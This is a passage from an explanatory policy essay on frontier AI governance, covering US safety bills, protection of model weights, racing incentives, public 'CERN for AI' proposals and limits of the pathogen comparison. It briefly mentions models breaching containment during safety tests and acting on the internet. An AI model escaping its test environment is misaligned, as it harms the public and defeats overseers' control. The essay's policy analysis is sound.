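| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |
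| Limits on the pace of development | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly | Regulator could set them |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that set a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan's revision dropped the national standard, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the original would have required companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the Government Accountability Office to check every year that auditors were still independent of the companies they audited.

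Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package of AI bills, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues thought it the strongest of the three but noted that most of it would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in AI. Like the DNA screening bills, any AI bill introduced this year will lapse in January and have to be reintroduced.

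These bills apply to whoever develops a frontier model, much as select agent law covers anyone who holds a listed pathogen. This is better than regulating by sector, which could make universities a loophole. The EU's AI Act already has something like this loophole because it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Moving a project from a company to a university could put it outside the Act without making the model any less dangerous.

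### Guarding the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole product of a training run and leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. In 2024 the research organization RAND described five levels of security for weights. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable states, and RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

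Companies have improved their security since then. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened protection for the weights of its strongest model, though it did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they strengthened security again after their cryptography findings. No outside body has published a comparison of how well each developer protects its weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains.

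Insiders are a weakness in any sector. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was secretly working with Chinese firms. He had copied files for about a year, even though Google has one of the best security departments in the world. American law requires background checks on people who handle select agents, but apparently not on people who can copy a frontier model.

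A university would find it harder than a company to keep frontier AI research secure. Students and visitors come and go, many use their own computers, and each laboratory may run its own systems. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the staff, as it would in academic cryptography. Universities can run secure sites. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins' Applied Physics Laboratory have done classified work for decades, but they have guards and cleared employees and are separate from ordinary campus life. Moving frontier AI research to one of them would be more like moving it to a government laboratory than to academia.

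The number of copies matters as well as how well each is guarded. Suppose that, to help with testing, a company gave its weights to 20 university laboratories, and each had a 2% chance per year of losing them to a thief. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one copy got out would be

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

The company would do better to keep the weights even if its own chance of losing them was 20%. The LLaMA leak shows that the worry is realistic. Testers can avoid the problem by working on the company's machines, though the company may then be able to watch what they do.

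### Who would slow down?

An AI company that pauses may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't. Many people inside the companies seem to recognize this. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a sponsor of a bill on self-improving AI. Signing required little of them, but they would have had less reason to ask if they had expected their own companies to slow down alone.

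Universities don't answer to investors, and professors can drop a project without bankrupting their employer. But researchers would still race to publish, and a university with the world's best model would probably want to keep its lead. AI researchers often release code and weights with their papers, so academic credit rewards disclosures that a security officer would want to prevent.

Academic AI research also depends on the companies it might criticize. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* reported that the institute takes money from industry partners as well as from donors and government grants, and that many researchers were losing the resources for ambitious work. A tester who needs early access to a company's next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one, much as NSABB members with NIH grants had a reason not to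 offend NIH.

Even so, a tenured professor is in a better position to publish bad news than a company employee or a hired auditor. This independence matters more for testing models than for building them, because a tester's job is to find problems. Universities would be more useful as testers if public money paid for their work and companies couldn't withdraw access after an unwelcome result.

### A public laboratory

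Some people want frontier research done outside both universities and companies. Since at least 2017, scientists and politicians have called for a "CERN for AI," named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. The proposals differ over what the laboratory would do.

The mildest version gives public researchers more computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed spending 20 billion euros on AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and compared the plan to CERN. If each chip matched an H100, four such sites would have about 2% of the capacity that the Stanford index counted worldwide, which is enough for serious research but not to overtake the leading companies.

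A second group would build a laboratory for safety research alone. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an international AI Safety Project with access to advanced models and ample computing power. They warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and that companies might be reluctant to share their models. But the project would not add another competitor at the frontier, and it could run tests too expensive for a single university.

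Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most ambitious plan, also in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Supporters of such a plan have strong arguments. A single laboratory would have nobody to race and could stop when its owners told it to. Governments could build in its security from the start, and inspectors would have only one site to visit.

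Almost all of those benefits depend on the ban. If companies continue building dangerous models, the public laboratory adds to $N$, the number of dangerous projects in the earlier formula. At least the United States and China would have to agree to a ban, with some way to check that neither was cheating. A ban would also give whoever controlled the laboratory a great deal of power. A public laboratory could remove the profit motive without ending the race, because governments can be as competitive as companies. In November 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks.

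CERN itself is an awkward model for AI research. Its budget is well under 1% of private investment in American AI, and few people expected to make money from the particles it was looking for. Its founding convention also forbids military work and requires it to make its results public. Those rules suit particle physics, but a laboratory that discovered how to make a dangerous AI model would need to be able to keep the method secret.

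A safety laboratory looks like the better first step, because it would be useful even if the companies kept building frontier AI. The larger plan makes sense only once governments can enforce a limit on everyone, and by then they might be able to regulate the companies directly.

### How far does the comparison with pathogens hold?

An escaped model is less dangerous than an escaped virus in one respect. A virus can spread from one infected worker without anyone's help, while a copy of a model does nothing until somebody runs it, and the largest models need expensive computers. But people can copy weights perfectly and send them abroad in hours, no population becomes immune to them, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The breaches during safety tests also show that a model able to act on the internet can cause harm outside the laboratory without anyone stealing it.

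Containing a frontier AI model is different from containing a pathogen. A careful university team may be as safe as a careful company team when handling a pathogen, since both can work with a small sample in a sealed room. A frontier model is a large set of files that many engineers use every day, and companies make money from it by connecting it to millions of people. Much of the risk comes after release, when a university would have to run a service around the clock to monitor for misuse as a company does.

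The profit motive is also far stronger in AI. Nobody could sell the H5N1 findings, but AI companies sell general ability, and dangerous skills often come with it, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. A company can't easily remove the dangerous part and keep the product, so voluntary restraint means giving up more than it did for the scientists who turned against mirror life.

The government cannot stop frontier companies by withholding grants, as NIH could with researchers in 2014, because the companies get their money from investors and customers. Officials can apply pressure in other ways, such as through contracts, export controls and early testing, and the companies reportedly paused their cryptography research when the NSA asked. This pressure is less reliable than a law because it depends on who is in office and how much a company fears them.

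Moving frontier research into universities on federal grants would let the government influence that research through funding again. But the government would have to replace much of the private investment and stop companies from continuing the research on their own. If it could stop them, it would hardly need to replace their investment.

Hardware may offer a better point of control. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Governments can track large chip purchases without knowing what each laboratory is working on, much as they can screen DNA orders through a fairly small number of suppliers. This would work for universities, companies and ministries. It does more to limit who can train a frontier model than who can misuse one, because running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.
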